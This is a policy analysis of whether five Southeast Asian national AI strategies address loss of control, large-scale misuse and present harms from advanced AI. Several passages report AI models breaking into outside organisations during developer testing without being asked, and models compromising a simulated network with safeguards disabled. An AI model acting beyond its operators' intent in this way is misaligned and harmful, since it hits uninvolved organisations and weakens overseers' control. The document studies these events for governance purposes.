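# Whether Southeast Asian national AI strategies address risks from advanced AI

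## What counts as advanced AI risk, and which documents are compared

Indonesia, Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines are five of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional body that decides by consensus. All five have published national AI strategies and have since added guidelines or proposed rules. Vietnam has also passed a law. Companies in the region have adopted AI quickly. *The Balancing Act*, a July 2026 overview by Woo and Yeoh from a Malaysian government-backed technology centre, cites a McKinsey study in which nearly half of Southeast Asian companies had moved AI beyond the pilot stage, compared with 35% worldwide.

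None of the five countries is home to a company that builds the world's strongest models. Their firms and ministries mostly import them or adapt models that others have released. This raises the question of whether their governments have any policy for the worst harms such models could cause, or leave that to the countries where the developers are based. In this report, "advanced AI risk" means loss of control, large-scale misuse, and failures of the strongest models that could cause very wide harm, such as a fault in one model on which thousands of firms depend.

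### The terms

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and people can build it into many products, whatever its maker intended. *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists writing, coding, translating and generating images as typical tasks. For example, in May 2025 Malaysia, a neighbour of the five countries, announced that its "sovereign" AI system used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Kristina Fong Siew Leng of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (*What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, Fulcrum, February 2026).

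A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, is an example. The set of frontier models changes within months, so a rule that lists today's strongest models by name will soon leave out newer, more capable ones.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The closest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when a model under test at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face on its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The model plainly went beyond what its operators wanted, but the break-in alone does not establish that they could not have stopped it. Press reports tend not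 to make this distinction. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) explains that an AI agent "goes rogue" when it takes action beyond its task, which is a much weaker condition than loss of control.

People have observed precursors to loss of control, but not loss of control itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an August survey of research needs, finds growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities that would undermine control, but judges them still insufficient for an actual loss of control. It takes that judgement from the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in. The survey also finds early signs that highly autonomous systems are an imminent concern. In October, *Assessing the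 Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argued for continued monitoring of the component abilities, and warned that regulators who overestimate the danger may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency found that AI made attackers faster and more persistent and cut their costs, though the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

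Present harms are the scams, deepfakes, biased decisions and privacy breaches already common in the region. Some occur without bad intent. Woo and Yeoh point out that models trained for a global market often handle the region's smaller languages badly, so a chatbot may give biased or abusive answers in a local dialect, or miss a danger it would catch in English.

These categories overlap. A deepfake scam, for example, is both misuse and a present harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups AI-assisted crime, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. That scheme sorts risks by cause, but scale also matters when judging a national strategy. Prosecuting voice-cloning fraud addresses misuse, but it does not prepare a government for an AI-run attack on its power grid. This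 report therefore counts misuse as an advanced AI risk only when it is large-scale.

### Why governments took up these risks in 2026

Governments took up these risks in 2026 largely because AI companies disclosed that their own models had got into other people's systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models were behind a security incident that Hugging Face had reported the week before (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that its models had hacked three more organisations, the earliest in April. It found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the victims told the company that they had not noticed the intrusion (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests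 that summer (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In September a group of national leaders, including Singapore's prime minister, cited such break-ins as a reason to act in a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,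 so the result shows what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The NCSC still concluded that progress at the frontier changes the risk calculation for every organisation (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

The July disclosures are relevant to loss of control because nobody had asked the models to attack those companies. The December result is mainly relevant to misuse because it shows what a person with a model without safeguards could attempt. A government could reasonably worry about only one of these risks, and a policy for one may not help with the other.

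### Strategies, guidelines, drafts and laws

A strategy is a government plan that sets goals and assigns tasks to ministries, sometimes with a budget. Officials have to take it seriously if a cabinet or prime minister has approved it, but it contains no rules for private companies. Someone reading a list of AI policies can therefore easily overestimate what anyone is required to do.

A guideline describes good practice for the people who build or use AI. It is a form of soft law, the legal term for guidelines and frameworks that nobody is legally obliged to follow. Ignoring soft law can still have minor consequences. A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice on AI may face a more difficult inspection, but the supervisor cannot fine it solely for departing from that advice.

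Even a strictly worded draft has no force, and it can stay a draft for a long time. Thailand began drafting an AI law in 2023 but made little progress for two years. Fong writes in Fulcrum that by early 2026 officials were revising the draft principles after a 2025 public consultation, with no clear date for passage. Fong also expected Indonesia's president to sign AI regulations in early 2026, but in July Woo and Yeoh still counted Indonesia among the countries proposing rules.

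A law is binding and usually carries penalties. Many AI laws are risk-based, meaning they sort AI systems by the harm they could do and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. A law can have several relevant dates. Vietnam's legislature passed its AI law in December 2025, the law entered into force in March 2026, and its provisions take effect in phases over four years. At the time of Fong's article, the government had yet to settle the details of enforcement or appoint the authorities. An executive can also make binding rules without a parliamentary vote, as Indonesia's president would by signing the planned regulations. Binding rules may still require very little if they contain only principles.

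The table lists the main documents from the five countries. For texts that were not yet final, the last column gives the month the status refers to.

| Country | Document | Date | Issuing body | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0 | December 2023 | Smart Nation and Digital Government Office | Government plan; no duties on companies |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework | First edition 2019; edition for AI agents January 2026 | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with the Personal Data Protection Commission on earlier editions | Voluntary guideline |
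| Vietnam | National strategy on AI research, development and application to 2030 | January 2021 | Prime Minister | Directs state bodies; no duties on companies |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | December 2025 | National Assembly | Binding; in force since March 2026, in phases |
| Indonesia | National AI Strategy 2020–2045 | August 2020 | Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology | Government plan; no duties on companies |
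| Indonesia | Circular letter on AI ethics | December 2023 | Ministry of Communication and Informatics (now Communication and Digital Affairs) | Soft law |
| Indonesia | AI governance guidelines for banks | 2025 | Financial Services Authority | Guideline for one sector |
| Indonesia | Presidential regulations on AI | Signature expected in early 2026 | President | Still a proposal in July 2026, per Woo and Yeoh |
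| Thailand | National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027 | July 2022 | Cabinet | Directs state bodies; no duties on companies |
| Thailand | Guidelines for generative AI governance | 2024 | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Voluntary guideline |
| Thailand | Draft principles for an AI law | Consultation in 2025 | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Draft; still a proposal in July 2026 |
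| Philippines | National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 | July 2024 | Department of Trade and Industry | Government plan; no duties on companies |
| Philippines | AI bills | Several, at different dates | Members of Congress | Drafts; still proposals in July 2026 |

The table leaves out data-protection and cybersecurity laws, which are not AI policies. They still matter because, as Fong finds, countries in the region commonly add non-binding AI rules to these older, binding laws. For example, a hospital that feeds patient records to a chatbot may break a privacy law even in a country with no AI law. The table also leaves out ASEAN's joint guides, which none of the five countries has to follow.

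### Four questions to put to each document

Almost every government text on AI contains the word "safety" somewhere, so counting mentions would settle nothing. Four questions do better:

1. Does the text name the risk?
2. Is a body responsible for it?
3. Is anyone under a duty because of it?
4. Can the state check?

The four questions are this reference's own, and no government has agreed to them. They also don't measure whether a policy is wise, since a country might have good reasons to answer no to all four and spend its money on fighting fraud instead.

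For the first question, a document counts as naming the risk of loss of control if it describes AI systems acting against their operators' wishes, even if it doesn't use that exact phrase. A general promise of "trustworthy" or "human-centred" AI is not enough, because a ministry could keep that promise by fixing a biased loan model.

The second requires an institution with this particular risk in its remit, so an AI office, or even an AI safety institute, is not enough by itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both institutions test advanced AI, but only the Korean one clearly meets this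 requirement for loss of control.

For the third question, a duty is something that a developer, seller or user must do and can be penalized for not doing. Guidelines and drafts do not count, because neither can be enforced.

The fourth question covers a regulator's technical capacity as well as its legal powers. A regulator may have the right to demand a model's test results but no staff who can judge their quality. Woo and Yeoh describe the region's technical capacity for this work, which includes deliberately attacking a model to find its faults, as limited compared with that of the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan. A regulator can also check little if it sees only what a company chooses to send. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at a leaders' meeting in October 2026 that what governments now know about the safety of frontier models comes from the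 developers, AsiaOne reported.

The answers can differ for the same document. For example, a law that requires companies to report any serious AI incident might well cover a break-in like the ones in July 2026, even if it doesn't mention loss of control. Such a law deserves some credit, but calling it a policy on loss of control would be a stretch, because the duty to report begins only once the harm is under way and nobody has to test for the danger beforehand. Cases like this get a no on the first question and a qualified yes on the third.

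The same rule can also score very differently for different risks. Take a rule that makes anyone who publishes a deepfake label it, with a media regulator in charge and a fine for leaving the label off. For deception it passes all four questions. The text names the danger, which is that people take a fake for the real thing. The regulator is responsible, the publisher has a duty, and an official can look at a suspect video and see whether it carries a label. (Proving that an unlabelled video is a fake takes more work, but the power to investigate is there.)

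The rule fails all four questions when they are asked about loss of control. It does not mention AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, and the regulator's remit covers only published media. A developer whose model escapes from a test has breached no duty, because it has published no video. OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with the rule on the day its models broke into Hugging Face. An official could also inspect every label in the country without learning whether any model does what its operators tell it to do.

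## The case that the strategies overlook advanced AI

Critics of AI policy in Southeast Asia think the national strategies fail to address risks from advanced AI, just as a rule on deepfake labels would. They see the strategies as plans for growth and adoption, and say the ethics principles governments have added do not cover frontier models.

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. It calls frontier AI a "blind spot" for the region and says safety policy "takes a backseat" while governments plan their digital economies. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the study in August with AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that runs research and training on AI governance. Chua co-founded AI Safety Asia and Tham works there, so the finding suits their mission, which is a reason to check how they reached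 it.

Opinion writers have made similar complaints about ASEAN. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) describes AI regulation as a "deepening governance gap". Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, warn that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing will not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage of frontier technology.

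### Why ethics principles might not be enough

The first argument is that ministries expecting large economic gains from AI tend to write strategies about skills, infrastructure and investment. ASEAN expects AI to raise the region's GDP by 10–18%, or about $1 trillion, by 2030, according to Chua and colleagues. Even Singapore, which has done more on safety than its neighbours, plans to use its upcoming turn as ASEAN chair to spread AI among smaller businesses and ease cross-border data flows, as Baharudin reported in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

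ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance has seven principles: transparency, fairness, security, reliability, human-centricity, privacy and accountability. National guidelines contain similar lists. A bank in Manila that used a foreign chatbot to answer its customers could tell them they were talking to a machine, check the answers for bias, guard the data and name a manager who is responsible. It would then have followed the principles about as well as anyone could ask, without learning whether the underlying model would help a stranger write malware, or whether the model broke into another company's systems while its developer was testing it. Making the principles compulsory would not help much, because they would still apply to the bank and not to the developer.

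The terms "security" and "reliability" do not specify what a company should test for, though they could be read broadly to cover a model that acts against its operators.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts ASEAN's expanded guide, published in January 2025, among the frameworks that offer guidance on general-purpose AI, so critics go too far if they say the region's guidance never covers such models. But the guide focuses on present harms. According to Chua and colleagues, it deals with six risks of generative AI, including misinformation, privacy breaches and deepfakes.

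### Skills ahead of ethics

The best evidence that the strategies are growth plans comes from *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* (Keith, 2024), published in *Global Policy*. Keith asked why Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body whose only Southeast Asian member was Singapore, and compared the four countries' AI policies with those of the Partnership and two of its members, Singapore and Australia.

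The study used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a document each group takes up. It also used content analysis, in which a researcher reads the texts and sorts passages by purpose. The four non-members emphasised human capital (education, training and skills) most, while the Partnership, Australia and Singapore emphasised ethics most.

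Keith's result does not show that the whole region puts human capital ahead of ethics, because Singapore does the reverse and Keith did not study the Philippines. The result also measures only the relative emphasis on each topic. A strategy with thirty pages on training engineers and one excellent page on loss of control would still count as emphasizing human capital. An ethics chapter, meanwhile, could cover fairness and privacy at length without mentioning frontier models. The result therefore supports the claim that most of these strategies are about growth, but it leaves open whether they omit advanced AI.

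Keith also found that the ethical content of the different policies was broadly compatible. The critics would not like Keith's advice to international bodies, which is to put less weight on ethics and more on human capital if they want these countries to join.

The pattern also appears in Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a July study of African AI strategies, found that every government it examined presented AI as a tool for economic transformation. Nigeria tied AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to become the continent's AI hub. The governments addressed safety unevenly and focused mostly on near-term risks. This suggests that the omission is related to the purpose of national AI strategies or to the position of countries that import the technology, but the comparison cannot separate these explanations because both regions are importers.

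### How the "blind spot" finding was reached

Keith measured emphasis, whereas Chua and colleagues made a direct judgement about frontier AI. They covered Timor-Leste and the ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN. AI Safety Asia held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 1,000 participants and about 30 panellists from government, business, universities and civil society. Chua and colleagues wrote country profiles from the panellists' points, filled gaps from policy documents and other published reports, and sent the drafts to the panellists for review. The profiles cover events up to June 2025.

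Discussion sessions are a good way to learn what informed people in a country think matters, but a weaker way to establish that something is missing. The paper says that its profiles are not comprehensive and that the presence of officials may have steered the discussion towards government action. Coverage was also uneven. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, while Vietnam, which later passed the region's first AI law, shared one with Brunei and Laos.

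The profiles partly support this criticism. None of the five countries' strategies, as profiled, addresses loss of control over AI. Vietnam's 2021 strategy did not mention the need for a framework to govern AI safety.

Chua and colleagues use "frontier AI" broadly, to cover advanced generative AI, agentic AI (systems that act without constant human direction) and artificial general intelligence. Their main example of the blind spot is that only Singapore and Thailand had issued procedures for the risks of generative AI. But a country could stop being an example by adopting procedures that deal only with deepfakes and invented answers, even if it had done nothing about loss of control.

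Their other category, catastrophic risk, has the opposite problem because it covers only low-probability disasters such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They put most other harms, such as job losses and misinformation, under "societal" risks. An AI-run attack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week fits neither category well, although the Indonesian or Thai government might reasonably plan for misuse on that scale.

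They also write that the blind spot exists "across the board", but their own evidence contradicts this. Singapore designated an AI safety institute in 2024 and was testing models with Japan by early 2025. Officials in Vietnam had also considered large general-purpose systems, whether or not their draft law was adopted. A footnote to the Vietnam profile describes the draft's special tier for "high impact" systems, defined by their broad scope, large user base and heavy use of computing power.

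### Enforcement and the power to stop a system

*Beyond the Matrix* makes a different main complaint, that the region's rules have no force. It is a short article by Hpone Thit Htoo, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Htoo compared ASEAN's guide with the main AI documents of Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, using the European Union and the United States as reference points, and classified each by its general approach. The comparison leaves out Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

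Htoo names four gaps: no binding enforcement, wide differences in national readiness, weak oversight of data centres, and ASEAN's absence as a bloc from global AI bodies. The first gap largely remained in February 2026, when Fong found in Fulcrum that most of the region's frameworks were still voluntary. But Htoo does not discuss loss of control, and a binding rule may be unrelated to that risk.

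Htoo cites a June 2025 investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysia and used export-restricted American chips there to train AI models. Htoo treats this mainly as a problem for American export controls, but it also shows that companies can train models on advanced chips in Southeast Asia, even though no frontier developer is based there. This makes it harder for governments that host data centres with such chips to treat the development of powerful models as other countries' responsibility.

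The study that comes closest to addressing loss of control is *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a 2025 policy brief from Cambridge by Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know how well governance in the region matched public worries about AI. They reviewed national AI policies and data protection laws as they stood in March 2025, consulted 23 stakeholders and checked for particular provisions, including ones on inclusion and the environment. They found that most ASEAN policies lacked ways to override, repair or decommission a system that causes problems.

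Singapore did best on this test. Its framework set out three levels of human involvement in a decision and based the choice among them on the likelihood and severity of harm. Thailand insisted on human authority over deployment. Indonesia mentioned risk assessments without technical detail, Vietnam included security only as a general principle, and the Philippines had little. No country had explicit procedures for repairing or withdrawing a system that behaved harmfully.

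This is a real gap, since loss of control depends largely on whether people can stop a system. However, the gap is in the rules for users of AI. The 2026 break-ins began in developers' tests, so a hospital's ability to switch off its own diagnostic software would not have stopped them.

### What the silence shows

All these studies report that something is missing from the documents, but concluding that governments *overlook* advanced AI also requires knowing why it is missing. Officials may never have thought about loss of control, or they may have considered it and dismissed it. They may also have left it to cybersecurity and defence bodies, in which case a strategy from a trade or technology ministry is the wrong place to look.

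If officials had dismissed the risk, one would expect traces of the decision, such as a minister's speech ranking the dangers or a clause dropped between drafts. The closest available evidence is a poll that AI Safety Asia took alongside its roundtables. Chua and colleagues report that close to 70% of participants wanted governments to focus on societal risks over existential ones. These participants had clearly heard of existential risks and ranked them lower. But the poll is weak evidence of what the drafters thought, because the participants included students and company staff as well as officials, they had chosen to attend an event about AI safety, and governments had already written most of the strategies by then.

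If a government were unaware of advanced AI, the subject would be missing from its speeches, staff training and security plans as well as its strategy. The dates alone make ignorance plausible for three of the five countries. Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand issued their strategies between 2020 and July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought general-purpose models to most governments' attention. The strategies' omission of frontier models therefore reveals very little.

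The Philippines is a harder case because its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI from the first global AI safety summit, in November 2023, eight months before its Department of Trade and Industry launched the current roadmap. Someone in the government had therefore considered the subject by then, though perhaps no one at the trade department thought it was part of their job.

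Delegation ought to be the easiest explanation to check. If the strategies had delegated the risk, a cybersecurity agency or defence ministry would have it in its mandate, with staff, a budget and a rehearsed plan. The public signs are not encouraging. ASEAN Beat's *AI Moves Fast. Southeast Asia’s Cybersecurity Policy Doesn’t* (April 2026) argued that the region's defences were falling behind the models, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system built for security. Indonesia was already struggling with more ordinary attacks. One in June 2024 hit 282 government agencies, and a year later they had recovered only 2% of the breached data. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has published guidelines on securing AI systems, but protecting a system from attackers is a different task from preventing it from harming people.

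Defence planners do seem to be asking whether they can use frontier models for maritime surveillance and air defence without giving up human control, according to Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security*. This concerns only the armed forces' own systems, which are a small part of the problem. Defence ministries also keep plans secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that further plans exist.

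Officials may instead have known about the risk but had nobody to work on it. Chua and colleagues suggest that limited administrative capacity may explain why several countries missed the global AI summits, since officials at the roundtables said they wanted to be represented. Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)* adds that some summits were invitation-only, that governments were reluctant to side with either Washington or Beijing, and that most countries in the region spend less than 1% of GDP on research. (It also names Singapore as the only Southeast Asian delegation at the 2024 Seoul summit, while Chua and colleagues also list the Philippines.) If capacity is the obstacle, governments should act quickly once they have a usable text to adapt. Brunei did this with general AI ethics, when a working group turned ASEAN's principles into a draft national guide within three months. Nobody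 had yet offered the region a comparable template for loss of control.

### What changed after the studies

All four comparative studies predate the events that would best test them: Vietnam's AI law, the model break-ins of July 2026 and the leaders' statement that followed in September. Keith's article was final by September 2024. The Cambridge brief covers events up to March 2025 and the Brookings report up to June 2025. The latest event in Htoo's undated article is also from June 2025.

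Some findings are already out of date. Chua and colleagues wrote of ASEAN's work that agentic AI and artificial general intelligence "have not yet been considered". In January 2026, Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents, according to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption*. The framework is voluntary and is not regional policy, but it means that at least one of the five governments has addressed agentic AI.

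Vietnam's law disproves the claim that the region has no binding rules on AI, but it may do less to answer the critics' other points. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, explains that the duties in risk-based laws like this, such as documentation, testing and human oversight, aim to stop AI from making bad decisions about people. A bank could meet all these duties for its loan software. Whether they also bind the foreign developer of a general-purpose model depends on the wording of the law.

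## The case for putting present harms and development first

Even if the critics are right about what the strategies omit, governments may have had good reasons for the omissions. A ministry in Jakarta or Manila has to deal with fraud, fake videos, workers who fear for their jobs and districts with unreliable internet. It could reasonably decide to put staff and money into these problems before loss of control over AI, of which people have so far seen only precursors.

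Officials rarely say outright that present harms and development should come first. The closest to an official statement is the *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026) from the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN's governments set up to run education and community programmes. It argues that AI helps a country develop only if people can use, access and trust it. The report therefore gives priority to digital and AI literacy and to ways for small businesses and young people to earn a living from the technology. It also treats cybersecurity as a core public service.

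### Harms that governments can already count

The case is strongest on fraud. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in July 2026 that victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88 billion (AsiaOne, *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says*, 2026) and $114.1 billion (The Straits Times, *Scam losses soar in Asia*, 2026) to transnational online scams in 2025. The range for 2023 was $18–38 billion. The low end for 2025 is more than twice the high end for 2023, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same countries.

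Many of the syndicates work from fortified compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) cites a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people staff such centres, many of them victims of trafficking. The industry therefore harms some of the people who carry out the scams as well as those who lose their savings.

UNODC blames AI, cryptocurrency, secure messaging apps and satellite internet for fraud on this scale, according to SC Media's *Southeast Asia’s cyber-fraud industry expands globally, costing billions* (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon explain that AI lets one scammer hold many conversations at once, copy a relative's voice or appear on video as somebody else. But the UNODC totals cover all transnational online scams, whether or not the criminals used AI, so they do not show how much of the loss AI causes.

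Another present problem is that models perform poorly in the region's smaller languages. People in Southeast Asia speak more than 1,000 languages, and Roupakia and colleagues warn that AI training data contain too little of many of them. Ee and Kraprayoon add that requests in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards. Neither work gives a failure rate, so the problem is plausible but its size is unclear.

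Access is also very unequal. Singapore receives nearly all of the region's funding for what Eco-Business' *Singapore dominates Southeast Asia AI funding as investment surges* (2026) calls "Native AI". Its neighbours still need basics such as stable internet, electricity and computing power before they can develop much AI of their own. A government in that position could see a strategy built around skills and infrastructure as its only realistic option.

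### What people in the region worry about

Public opinion gives the governments some support, though less than it first seems to. Roupakia and colleagues used the 2021 World Risk Poll, which Gallup ran for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country" over the next 20 years. Vietnam (50%), Thailand (49%) and Singapore (48%) had the largest shares answering "help", while in Indonesia more people expected harm than help.

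A question about theft of personal information online drew a stronger response, with 43% of respondents in Southeast Asia "very worried", compared with 21% worldwide. That fits a policy of prioritizing privacy and fraud prevention.

The question about AI is harder to interpret. An Indonesian who answered "harm" may have been thinking of losing a job or of an AI system that nobody could stop. Gallup also asked it a year before ChatGPT came out. Roupakia and colleagues note that when the polling company Ipsos asked about AI products and services in 2025, about 80% of Indonesians and Thais saw more benefits than drawbacks.

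The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked people who inform or influence policy which three of eight geopolitical events were "top concerns for the government in your country" (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Southeast Asia*). Global scam operations came second, half a percentage point behind the leadership of US President Donald Trump. The share choosing scams was 60.8% in Thailand, 57.7% in Singapore, 56.4% in the Philippines, 46.2% in Vietnam and 45.3% in Indonesia. On a separate question about the region's main challenges, climate change came first, at 60%, with unemployment and recession at 45.9%.

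Neither list of answers included AI, so respondents who feared losing control of it could not say so. The survey is good evidence that governments care about scams, but it cannot show that they care less about advanced AI.

ISEAS also runs a climate survey, and in 2026 the most common worry about the move to renewable energy was energy prices and the cost of living, according to Xinhua's *Energy prices, cost of living top ASEAN energy transition concerns* (2026). CNA's *Climate fears rank behind economic survival in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that economic survival remained the main concern of ordinary citizens. If people put household bills ahead of climate change, which already brings floods and droughts, a minister would struggle to defend a large budget for preventing loss of control of AI.

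People in Southeast Asia also worry about losing their jobs to AI, though the level of worry varies by country. In 2025, Gallup International, which is separate from Gallup, asked people whether they feared that AI would replace their own jobs. The share who were worried minus the share who were not was +61 in the Philippines, +36 in Indonesia and only +2 in Thailand, according to The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026). The head of the company's Malaysian partner, See Toh Wai Yu, interprets such anxiety as doubt about whether workers can adapt in time, rather than resistance to the technology.

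Ipsos found more pessimism when it asked more broadly whether AI would lead to significant job losses. In Indonesia 85% thought so, as did 81% in the Philippines, 66% in Thailand and 59% in Singapore, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Study: 73% of Malaysians fear AI will lead to job loss*. But in a survey of workers by the research company Milieu Insight, job loss came behind privacy and over-dependence on AI as a concern, according to Thailand4's *Milieu Insight Study Reveals SEA Workers Fear AI Over-Dependence* (2026).

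| Survey | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | 2021 | Over 125,000 people in 121 countries | Whether AI will mostly help or harm | Southeast Asia: 33% help, 27% harm; world: 39% help |
| ISEAS, State of Southeast Asia | January–February 2026 | 2,008 people in 11 ASEAN countries, chosen for their knowledge and position | Government's top three concerns, from eight events | Scam operations 51.4% |
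| ISEAS, Climate Outlook | 2026 | 3,706 people in 11 ASEAN countries | Biggest concern about the energy transition | Energy prices and living costs 44.6% |
| Gallup International | 2025 | Over 60,000 people in 61 countries | Fear of losing one's own job to AI | Southeast Asia +27; world −9 |
| Ipsos Predictions | 2025 edition | 23,271 people in 33 countries | Whether AI will lead to significant job losses | World 65% |
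| Milieu Insight | Published April 2026 | 3,000 workers in six Southeast Asian countries | Concerns about AI | Over-dependence 53%, privacy 40%, job loss 34% |

None of these surveys asked people to weigh loss of control against fraud. The poll at AI Safety Asia's roundtables came closer to that comparison, and most of its self-selected participants put societal risks first. In contrast, Roupakia and colleagues report that the UN's Global Risk Report 2024 listed "AI and frontier technologies" among the ten risks most likely to become a crisis within seven years, particularly in East and Southeast Asia. That label is much broader than frontier models, though.

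### The argument from scarce resources

One argument for the governments' ranking is that skilled staff and money are scarce. An engineer who can judge a model's test results could instead trace a scam network or secure a hospital's records, and few ministries have many such people. Another is that the present harms are certain. Criminals will steal from Thai pensioners next year, whereas experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control over advanced AI is.

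The third step is that foreign companies build the frontier models. Those companies decide how to train a model and when to stop a test, and a Vietnamese rule would probably have little effect on either decision. The Vietnamese government has far more power over its own police, banks and telephone companies, so its efforts should achieve more there.

A rough calculation illustrates how much depends on this last step. Suppose a joint effort by the region's governments could cut scam losses by 1%. On UNODC's lowest estimate, that would save $880 million a year. Suppose the same effort, directed instead at preventing loss of control of AI, lowered the chance of a disaster that year by one in a million. The two efforts would be worth the same only if the disaster cost $880 trillion, which is more than seven years of world output.

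But if the effort lowered the chance by one in ten thousand, the disaster would need to cost only $8.8 trillion, less than a tenth of a year's world output. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the calculation leaves out deaths, which matter on both sides. Anyone who defends the ranking therefore has to show that a government without frontier developers has very little influence on the outcome, as well as that fraud is certain and loss of control is not.

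Even then, the argument's three steps only justify giving advanced AI a low priority in a strategy, not leaving it out altogether. A government could spend nearly everything on present harms and still pay two or three people to follow the findings of AI testers abroad.

### The quarrel over "apocalyptic" rhetoric

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI criticised some AI professionals' apocalyptic language, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they do and do not know. A journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

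The most relevant comment for Southeast Asia came from Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel. She complained that people had long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that "doesn't really matter", when the truth was more nuanced. A government that ignored loss of control because the extinction warnings sounded wild would be making the second of these mistakes.

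Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than the panel. He put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called scaremongering about it irresponsible, according to Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train frontier models, and Barral works for a company that builds such models. Their commercial interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond their word, though they don't make either of them wrong.

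Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, gave a more careful answer at the same event. He separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree, and called for a worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. A week earlier, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had written to governments and AI companies urging them to rein in a technology that posed "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). The UN therefore has no single position that a Southeast Asian ministry could adopt.

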